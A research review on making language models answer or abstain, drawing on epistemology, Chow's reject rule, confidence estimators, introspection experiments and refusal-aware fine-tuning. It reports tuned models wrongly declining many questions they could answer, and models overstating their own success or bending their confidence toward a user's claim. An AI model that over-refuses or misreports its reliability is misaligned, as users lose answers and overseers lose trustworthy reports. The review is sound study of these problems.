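# Making language models answer or abstain by outside checks of correctness instead of self-knowledge

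## The knowledge norm and the choice between answering and abstaining

Large language models write wrong answers in the same fluent and confident style as right ones. Their developers want a model to answer the questions it will get right and abstain on the rest. One approach relies on introspection, meaning a model's reports on its own states, based on some access to them. The developer asks the model what it knows and trusts the reply. The alternative is outside validation, in which the developer checks the model's answers against a standard that the model does not supply, such as a list of reference answers, a source document or a test result, and then trains or filters the model based on the results.

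The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as a model's refusal to provide an answer. The simplest example is "I don't know." Hedging is giving an answer but marking it as uncertain, in words ("probably Lisbon") or with a number ("Lisbon, 70%").

Philosophers have long discussed what condition a person must meet to assert something outright. If the person must know it, then the choice between answering and abstaining is partly a question about knowledge, and not only about how often the answers are correct.

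### The norm and its rivals

Williamson (1996) proposed the rule at the centre of that discussion, "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p", and defended it more fully in chapter 11 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Here p is any statement, and to assert it is to claim outright that it is true. The rule, usually called the knowledge norm of assertion, is only a necessary condition, so an assertion can meet it and still be rude or irrelevant. Williamson likens it to the rules of chess, which define the game. Someone who asserts without knowing still makes an assertion but lacks the authority to make it, much as a person can issue a command without the authority to do so.

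The evidence for the knowledge norm comes mostly from how people talk. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" could well be true, yet it sounds absurd. The norm explains why, since to assert the sentence properly, the speaker would have to know both that it is raining and that she does not know this. Nobody can know a falsehood, so she would both know and not know that it is raining. Hearers also challenge assertions with "How do you know?", even when the speaker never mentioned knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes a similar pattern in abstention. Someone who is asked "Is the shop open?" and feels badly placed to answer will normally reply "I don't know", although the question was about the shop, not her knowledge. A speaker who hedges under challenge, by retreating to "I think so" or "probably", replaces her claim with a weaker one.

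Several philosophers think the norm is too strict. Weiner defends a truth norm, under which speakers must assert only what is true. Kvanvig requires that speakers assert only what they justifiably believe, even if it later proves false. Lackey does not require belief, only that the statement be reasonable for the speaker to believe. In her best-known case, a creationist teacher who is aware of where the scientific evidence points tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The teacher does not believe this, so she does not know it, yet it seems right for her to say it.

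The norm also faces counterexamples in which the speaker is unlucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes a man who tells a friend that he has a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it. He breaks both the knowledge norm and the truth norm, though few people would blame him. DeRose replies by distinguishing primary propriety, which depends on whether the speaker follows the rule, from secondary propriety, which depends on whether she reasonably thinks she does. The cat owner's assertion has only secondary propriety. Critics find this reply too convenient, because if reasonably believing that one is following the rule is enough to make an assertion acceptable, the rule might as well have required only that.

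Whether a language model can assert anything is disputed, but models have evidently learned something about assertion from text. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences of the form "p, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted these less often than ordinary sentences and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. They accepted them far more readily when the speaker was only reading p aloud from a worksheet. The researchers then described speakers with different evidence and beliefs, and asked which sentences each speaker could say. The models' choices fitted a belief norm. They judged that a speaker whose evidence showed p, but who believed the opposite, could assert only the opposite. The test concerns imagined speakers, so it is indirect evidence about the models' own answers, but it gives no reason to expect that a model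 will abstain on its own whenever it does not know the answer.

### Knowing without being able to tell

The idea that a speaker can follow the knowledge norm simply by checking whether she knows relies on the KK principle, the thesis that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle in 1962, though for a demanding concept of knowledge, which requires evidence so conclusive that no further inquiry could give a reason to stop believing. The principle looks doubtful on other accounts of knowledge. Reliabilists, for instance, hold that knowledge is roughly true belief from a reliable process. A person may have such a belief while knowing nothing about the process, and then she has no obvious way of telling that she knows.

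Williamson's case against the principle does not depend on reliabilism. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. He argues that hardly any condition is luminous, starting with feeling cold, which seems as likely to be luminous as any. The steps below follow the reconstruction in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*.

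Someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She attends to how cold she feels all morning, but notices no change from one millisecond to the next.

1. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she does feel cold a millisecond later. Otherwise her belief could too easily have been false to count as knowledge, since the two moments are almost exactly alike.
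2. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
3. Together these imply that if she feels cold at any moment, she feels cold a millisecond later.
4. She feels cold at dawn. Repeating step 3 through the morning, she feels cold at noon, which is false.

If step 1 is true, the supposition in step 2 is false, so at some moment she feels cold and is in no position to know it. Williamson applies the same reasoning to knowledge, which people also gain and lose gradually, and concludes that at some moments a person knows something but cannot know that they know it.

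A second argument, from chapter 5 of the book, is aimed more directly at the KK principle. An observer estimates the height of a distant tree that is 600 inches tall. Because her eyesight is inexact, she can know that the tree is not *n* inches tall only if it is also not *n* + 1 inches tall. Suppose she knows about this margin for error and draws the consequences of what she knows. She knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By the KK principle, she knows that she knows this, so she can deduce, and thereby know, that it is not 1 inch tall. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that she knows the tree is not 600 inches tall, which she can't know because it is false.

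Most replies dispute the premises. Neta and Rohrbaugh deny that knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been false. In their example, a man drinks pure water and knows that it is pure, although a bystander would have poisoned it had she not just won a lottery. The example has force, but step 1 has independent support. If the woman does not feel cold a millisecond from now, and can detect no difference between then and now, it is hard to see how she could know that she feels cold now. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, object that the tree argument needs a reflective version of the margin principle as a premise. Even if the arguments succeed, they show only that the KK principle fails near a boundary, where a person barely still has knowledge, and not how common such failures are.

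The knowledge norm requires a speaker to know what she asserts, but not to know that she knows it. She can therefore follow the norm without being able to tell that she is following it, and can break it while feeling sure of herself. Ernest Sosa objects that "It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is raining" also sounds wrong, and that the norm by itself does not obviously explain why, since the speaker may well know that it is raining. Defenders of the norm have offered replies. In any case, a model's inability to report on its own knowledge would not settle whether its answers meet the norm.

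### Two ways to apply the norm to a model

The direct way to apply the knowledge norm is to put it in the instructions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the first author's birthday, adding "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts the model gave three different dates. None was in autumn, when the birthday falls, so all were wrong. This is a single anecdote about a model from early 2025, but it shows that the words "if you know" help only if something in the model separates the questions it can answer from those it cannot, and if that separation determines the reply.

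Outside validation does not require the model to judge whether it knows an answer. A developer can apply the outside standard at several stages, starting with the training data. The developer asks the model questions with known answers, sees which ones it gets wrong, and trains it to decline questions of that kind. In reinforcement learning, where rewards strengthen or weaken the behaviour behind a model's answers, the standard can set different rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that scores each answer when the model is used and withholds those with low scores, with the cut-off chosen on questions whose answers are known. A source check compares the model's answer with documents. Audits measure how often the finished system is wrong on questions kept out of its training, but they do not change individual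 answers.

Among these checks, only a source check can examine evidence about the claim the model has just made. Labels, rewards and cut-offs come from earlier questions, so relying on them for a new question means predicting that it resembles the earlier ones.

### When answering beats abstaining

All of these methods require deciding how sure the system must be to answer. That choice affects coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that receives 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 6 of those wrong has a coverage of 60%, a risk of 10% and an accuracy over all the questions of 54%. Abstaining more often always lowers coverage, and it usually lowers risk if the system drops its weakest answers first.

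Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best way to make this exchange for pattern-recognition systems. The same reasoning carries over to a model under a scoring rule that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right. The expected score of answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*L*) = *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

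Abstaining scores 0 for certain, so answering is better exactly when *p* > (1 − *p*)*L*. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, and hence

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. With *L* = 3 it is 0.75. At *p* = 0.8 an answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should give it; at *p* = 0.7 the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5 and a penalty of 9 puts it at 0.9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

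Chow's rule is more often stated in terms of losses, as in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and gives it only if that loss is below the fixed loss for abstaining. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, an abstention loss of 1/(1 + *L*) yields the threshold above. For *L* = 3, the abstention loss is 0.25, so the classifier answers when the chance of error is below a quarter.

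Most tests of language models set *L* = 0, so the threshold is zero and any guess beats "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made many fewer errors.

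Stating the scoring rule to the model helps only partly. In the same study, Kalai and colleagues added the rule to each question for four frontier models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at *L* = 3 means more than one wrong answer for every three right ones, or a risk above 25% on the questions the model chose to answer.

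These models were overconfident, which is one form of poor calibration. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. The usual example, from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make a model good at choosing what to answer. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.75 it will never answer. Full calibration is also not necessary for Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A developer can therefore train a model to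 answer or decline without getting it to produce probabilities, provided the penalty for errors stays fixed.

However, the knowledge norm requires knowledge rather than a probability above the threshold. The norms of assertion closest to Chow's rule are versions of the justification norm in which the justification required varies with context. On such a view, a cook who vaguely remembers making a curry for vegans may be entitled to say "There is no cheese in this curry" to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy. In Chow's terms, *L* is larger for the second guest.

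Williamson's norm is harder to match. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the probability that a given ticket lost is 0.999 after the draw but before anyone has heard the result. This exceeds the threshold for every penalty below 999, so the rule favours telling the holder "Your ticket did not win". Most people find it improper to say this on the odds alone, and Williamson's explanation is that the speaker does not know it. Some philosophers dispute the intuition, and it remains open whether a high probability can amount to knowledge in other cases. But if Williamson is right about the ticket, raising the penalty does not make the two rules agree. For any fixed penalty, a lottery with enough tickets would still clear the threshold. As the penalty *L* grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, and a model would have to abstain on nearly everything, including much that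 it knows.

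## How well a model can judge its own answers

Chow's rule compares a threshold with *p*, the probability that the model's best answer is right, but someone still has to estimate *p*. Asking the model takes the least effort. Outside validation is appealing largely because models are assumed to estimate *p* badly, for lack of reliable introspection. Testing that assumption requires distinguishing between a state inside the model that correlates with being right, the model's own report, and an outside observer's reading of the state. A model could have the state without reporting it, or report confidence without having the state.

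Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a model whose internal activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, though its answers did not. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered YES every time, but only half of the conclusions were valid. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on types of argument it had not been trained on. Here, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

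Just before replying, the model assigned probabilities to YES and NO, and the gap between them ranked the conclusions nearly as well as the probe did (0.89). But YES was more probable in every case. Moving the cut-off to a position chosen on labelled problems of other types raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger, 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe beat the gap by only 0.008. Probing the activations can therefore recover information missing from the model's report, but the output probabilities often already contain most of it.

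### How the main estimators work

The simplest confidence estimator is the probability of the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. Neither method requires labels, meaning answers that someone has marked right or wrong. However, both measure the probability of a particular wording, so the probability of a single answer can be split between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

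In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model judge its own answers. The model first answers a question. The developer then shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and takes the probability of "(A)" as the score, called P(True). Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question improves the score. The method can run without labels, but Kadavath and colleagues found it poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples, which contain labelled answers.

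Stated confidence is even more direct. The developer asks for a percentage, and the model writes one, either after answering or before trying. This requires no labels. The model itself reports its confidence, whereas with P(True) the developer reads the probability of the model's reply.

Semantic entropy measures agreement among samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, and the score is

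*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).

One of their test questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which is the protein variant KRAS G12C. Suppose six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names something else. Then *H* = 0.90. If all ten answers had the same meaning, *H* would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be 2.30. This method also needs no labels. Its weakness is that it can miss errors the model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times and score 0, just as it would if it were right.

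To train a probe, a developer asks the model many questions with known answers, records its activations on each, marks its answers right or wrong, and fits a classifier that predicts the marks from the activations. The classifier can then estimate how likely the model is to answer a new question correctly, even before the model writes anything. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, marked them, and trained the whole model, with an extra output added, to predict the share that were right.

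More access to the model does not guarantee a better score. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 pairings of model and task, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard

In encouraging early work, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. The largest was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, although replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both its accuracy and its calibration. P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. It also rose when the prompt included relevant evidence. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it went from 18% to 78% once the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the one in Idaho. P(IK) carried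 over less well to other tasks. A version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of just 0.61 on a test of completing passages of fiction, and adding that task to the training raised it to 0.85.

A predictor like this may have learned only which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model showed slight self-knowledge, giving an average P(IK) of 46% to 48% to the questions only it got right and 41% to those only the other did.

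*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns the comparison into a general test. A model with privileged access to its own state should judge that state better than another model that has the same outside information. Models have mostly failed this test when judging correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same task, was right 78.2% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence because Llama3-70B answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done as well, and accuracy was a poor measure of self-knowledge. The results were more informative when the predictors also saw the answers. Qwen, the stronger model, then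 judged both models' answers better than Llama did, so knowing the subject helped more than having written the answer.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide any self-knowledge models have. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the three main models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's chance of success was a good predictor of another's. On the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations did predict its success better. The gain was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score,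 and it appeared for facts but not for mathematics. This fits the 2022 finding. Recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while any model that reads a sum can detect what makes it hard.

Part of what a probe detects seems to be familiarity. When Ashuach and colleagues cut questions down to their names and nouns, the fragments still predicted much of the models' success on factual questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites research that located circuits involved in distinguishing known entities from unknown ones. Familiarity is useful for abstention because a model is unlikely to give a person's birthplace correctly if the name never appeared in its training data. But a model could recognize a famous footballer's name and still get his birthplace wrong, so familiarity is only indirect evidence that a given answer is right.

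Recent probes on newer models score well on an easy version of the task. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B, all before the model writes anything. The subject's popularity alone gave at most 0.60, so the probes were measuring more than popularity. The task was easy because the probes had to separate questions the model knew from questions it had failed in all eight attempts, leaving out the doubtful cases, where a developer most needs help.

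In two 2026 papers, a model's activations added little to predictions of correctness based on the prompt or output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the gain over features of the prompt was at most about three percentage points, which is within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, activations raised AUROC over the output alone by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a second task where the output was already nearly sufficient. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* offers a reason to expect small gains. A model's activations must encode whether it will refuse, because the model makes that decision, but they need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

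### What models report about their own ability

A model's reports about its own answers can also be wrong because the model may not put into words what its activations contain. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance, so the estimates had some value. Newer and larger models were not generally better at ranking the tasks, although the Claude models were improving.

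In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failure, which corresponds to *L* = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half. The models accepted and declined contracts roughly as they should have given the probabilities they stated, but they lost money because those probabilities were too high. Some models, notably Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned more after seeing their earlier failures, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts rather than because they got better at picking the ones they could complete.

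This kind of overconfidence persists in 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' predicted and actual success on command-line tasks. On the easier of two test sets, GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On the harder set, the models predicted lower success rates, but their actual rates fell even more.

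*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' reports about themselves for privileged access. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper compared each model's predictions of how often it would behave in a given way with measured rates, across nine evaluations of capability and of behaviour such as giving in to a user's pushback. The correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but asking the same about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

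For capability, the low scores are weaker evidence against introspection than they seem. Models that saw the questions did somewhat better here, with a correlation of 0.43 for themselves and 0.40 for AI in general. But Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in this evaluation was specific to a model, so self-knowledge could add very little. Either way, a developer can predict a model's results better from the average results of the other models, which correlated with them at 0.83 and don't require asking the model anything.

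The confidence a model reports also depends on how the user presents a claim. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) showed models 2,000 true statements, with the user claiming to know either that each was correct or that it was incorrect. The models then agreed or disagreed and gave a confidence score. Between the two framings, the calibration error of OpenAI's o3-mini differed by about 68 percentage points and that of Claude 3.5 Haiku by about 15. Some of the difference arises because a model that gives in to a mistaken user gives a wrong answer. But a model with a good sense of its own reliability would have lowered its confidence when it gave in.

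Models do somewhat better when they explain a choice than when they predict one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanation was a better guide to the model's behaviour in every family tested. This held even for Gemma 3 models, which write no hidden reasoning, so the advantage cannot come entirely from seeing a reasoning trace. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) shows that a model's access to its own reasons can be partial. A simple statistical model of past choices correctly predicted 80% of a language model's new choices, but the factor the language model named as decisive matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time. Neither study concerns correctness, so they are better evidence for self-knowledge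 in general than for trusting a model's stated probability.

### Experiments on introspection

The most direct evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state comes from experiments that change the state. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, requires that the report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state, and that the model not simply infer the state from its earlier output. The model should also represent the fact that it is in the state, but the experiments offer only indirect evidence of this.

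Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for the concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings and reported no injection in 100 trials without one. The same patterns did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the result.

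Open models show a similar ability, often stronger than their answers suggest. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied an injection that was clearly detectable in its internal states. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how a denial can arise in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the network respond to the injection and suppress others that produce a default "No". Removing the pattern of activation behind refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Models trained only to predict text lacked the ability, which appeared with later training on pairs of better and worse replies.

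Researchers disagree about how much the models can detect. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two large open models could detect that something unusual had happened but made up what it was, and their most common wrong guess was "apple". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model could partly identify the concept they had injected. With the document in the prompt, its guesses carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts it was. Perfect identification would carry 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common.

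These experiments rule out the claim that models never have access to their own states, but they are weaker evidence about whether models can detect their own wrong answers. An injected concept disturbs the model's processing from outside, whereas a model that has learned a false fact retrieves it in the ordinary way and may have nothing unusual to detect. This is consistent with a finding by Chi and colleagues (2025), cited by Ashuach and colleagues, that when models err because they recall incorrect knowledge, their internal states look the same as when they are right.

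### Why the estimates need outside labels

Models contain signals that help predict whether they are right, and their reports sometimes draw on their internal states. But the reliability of these reports varies with the model, the task and the wording of the question, and nobody can tell from a report alone whether it is reliable. The argument for outside validation should therefore start from this limitation rather than from the stronger claim that models cannot introspect.

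The same holds for a score that doesn't come from the model's own reports. Before Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off, their model's probabilities put the conclusions in nearly the right order but still led to the wrong reply half the time. They needed marked answers to discover this. Labels can also provide much of what a developer might want from introspection. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the marked answers of eight models. It predicted whether Llama3-70B was right far better than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. Its scores needed adjusting on a new set of questions, but labels for as little as 5% of the set were enough to make it as well calibrated as a predictor trained on that set from the start.

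## Fine-tuning a model to decline questions it got wrong

Developers can also use marked answers to change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains a model further on example questions paired with the replies the developer wants. In refusal-aware tuning, some of those replies are "I don't know". A test shows which questions the model gets wrong, so the developer doesn't have to guess which ones it should decline. The usual procedure has five steps.

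1. Put a large set of questions with reference answers to the model.
2. Compare each of the model's answers with the reference answer.
3. Sort the questions into "known", which the model got right, and "unknown", which it got wrong.
4. Write a target reply for each question: the answer if the question is known, a refusal if it is unknown.
5. Fine-tune the model on these targets, which raises the probability it gives to each token of the target reply.

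Here, "known" means only that the model answered the question correctly when tested. A lucky guess also gets this label, so "known" has a weaker meaning here than in the knowledge norm.

### R-Tuning

The best-known early version is *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to guess because it trains them to answer whether or not they have learned the fact. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Alignment for Honesty*. They trained Llama 2 13B on the reference answers to 8,000 trivia questions, about a quarter of which it could hardly have known. Its accuracy then fell to 87.7% on a separate set of easy questions, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Versions trained to decline unknown questions stayed at about 96%.

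Zhang and colleagues tested three open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, once on each training question. Their main version departs from step 4 by keeping the reference answer as the target for every question, even those the model got wrong. After the answer, they add "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The target continues with "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. The tuned model therefore still answers when it is unsure, but adds that it is unsure. A variant trains the model to abstain by replacing the answer to each question it got wrong with a phrase such as "It is impossible to know."

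The experiments used nine datasets. Five supplied training questions: ParaRel (short facts), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HotpotQA (questions that draw on several documents), and WiCE and FEVER (whether evidence supports a claim). HaluEval was held out for testing, and SelfAware, FalseQA and NEC supplied questions that have no answer. In the main experiments, the researchers trained models on questions from about half of the subject areas in ParaRel or MMLU, then tested them on new questions from those areas (in-domain) and from the other half (out-of-domain).

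The main version's score was average precision, which is 100 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. In-domain, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, but by less than one point in five of them. In the sixth, the largest model on MMLU scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Out-of-domain, R-Tuning scored higher in four of six comparisons, with differences ranging from 13 points higher to 3.5 points lower. Training on all five datasets together raised the average for each model size and the score on HaluEval, but some individual scores fell. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.0 on WiCE, compared with 65.5 after ordinary fine-tuning.

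The variant that abstains shows the exchange between coverage and risk more directly. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model on ParaRel, as shares of all questions:

| Test | Training | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Ordinary | 100% | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| In-domain | Abstaining variant | 44.0% | 38.3% | 5.7% |
| Out-of-domain | Ordinary | 100% | 41.8% | 58.2% |
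| Out-of-domain | Abstaining variant | 30.2% | 23.0% | 7.2% |

The variant removed most of the errors, but also a little under half of the right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty *L* for a wrong answer. In-domain, right answers fell by 28.2 points and wrong ones by 27.8, so the variant scores better when *L* is above about 1.01.

### Where to draw the line between known and unknown

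Models often give different answers to the same question, so later researchers sampled several answers to each question and measured the share that were correct. They then had to choose the share below which the model would be trained to decline.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 6 of 10 samples. With a cut-off of 0.5, the question counts as known and the developer trains the model to answer it, while with a cut-off of 0.9 it counts as unknown and the target becomes "I don't know". Either label can be right, because the cut-off works like the answer threshold in Chow's rule. The matching penalties for a wrong answer are 1 and 9. Answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2 under the first and 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 under the second. With a single sample, there is no cut-off to choose and the label depends on chance, so this question would count as known about six times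 in ten.

A success rate estimated from ten samples is still somewhat noisy. If the model's true success rate on a question is 0.8, it will get at least nine of ten right about 38% of the time, so the question will often meet a cut-off of 0.9.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the strictest cut-off. They sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. By this standard, 45% of the test questions counted as known for Llama 2 7B. Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if even one answer in ten was right. They also tried labelling each sample separately. A question the model answered correctly six times in ten would then appear ten times in the training data, six times with a right answer and four times with a refusal, so the data would reflect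 how often the model succeeds.

That last method made the model more cautious. On TriviaQA, the single-label version declined 48% of the questions that the original model had got wrong and the tuned model still could not answer correctly. Labelling each sample raised this to 68%. Over-refusal also rose, from 10% to 16% of the questions the original model had got right.

Cheng and colleagues trained separate models at different cut-offs and found that stricter ones produced more refusals. They preferred a strict cut-off because it raised what they call the truthful rate, which counts both correct answers and refusals of unknown questions. A model can score well on this measure by refusing often. At the strictest cut-off, a model that declined everything would score 55% on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries not used in training, it would score 75%, more than any of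 their tuned models. They also trained a model on the combined data for all the cut-offs, with a confidence level stated in each prompt. This model is more useful to developers because it answers more or less freely depending on the stated level, so they can change the penalty without retraining it.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the questions without using reference answers. They sampled ten answers per question and marked as unsure the half of the questions with the most varied answers. In all six tests on ParaRel, this worked better than comparing one answer with the reference, but on MMLU it did so in only two of six. Like semantic entropy, this method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

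### The factuality step in Llama 3

Meta described its use of the method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on a family of open models. It said this stage of training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add new knowledge. Llama 3 is given a passage from its pretraining data and writes a factual question about it. It then answers the question several times and grades each answer on whether it agrees with the passage and how informative it is. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal for the training data.

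The model grades its answers by comparing them with the passage, an outside standard, so it does not have to report what it knows, although it can still misread the passage. Because the passage comes from the pretraining data, a wrong answer means that the model saw the fact and failed to retain or recall it. Only questions that the model consistently gets wrong receive a refusal, so a question that it gets right in 6 of 10 samples would not. Because pretraining data can itself be false or contradictory, Meta also added a limited amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where this is common.

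### Why tuned models decline too much

The method's main drawback is over-refusal. After Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, it wrongly declined 19% of all test questions. Only 45% of the questions counted as known, meaning the model had answered them correctly in all ten attempts, so it declined about 43% of the known questions. The 70-billion-parameter version wrongly declined 11% of all questions.

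The problem can get worse on unfamiliar subjects. Zhang and colleagues report the untuned model's accuracy on all the ParaRel questions and on the ones their abstaining variant chose to answer. These figures imply that the 13-billion-parameter variant declined about 17% of the in-domain questions the untuned model got right, and about 40% of the out-of-domain ones.

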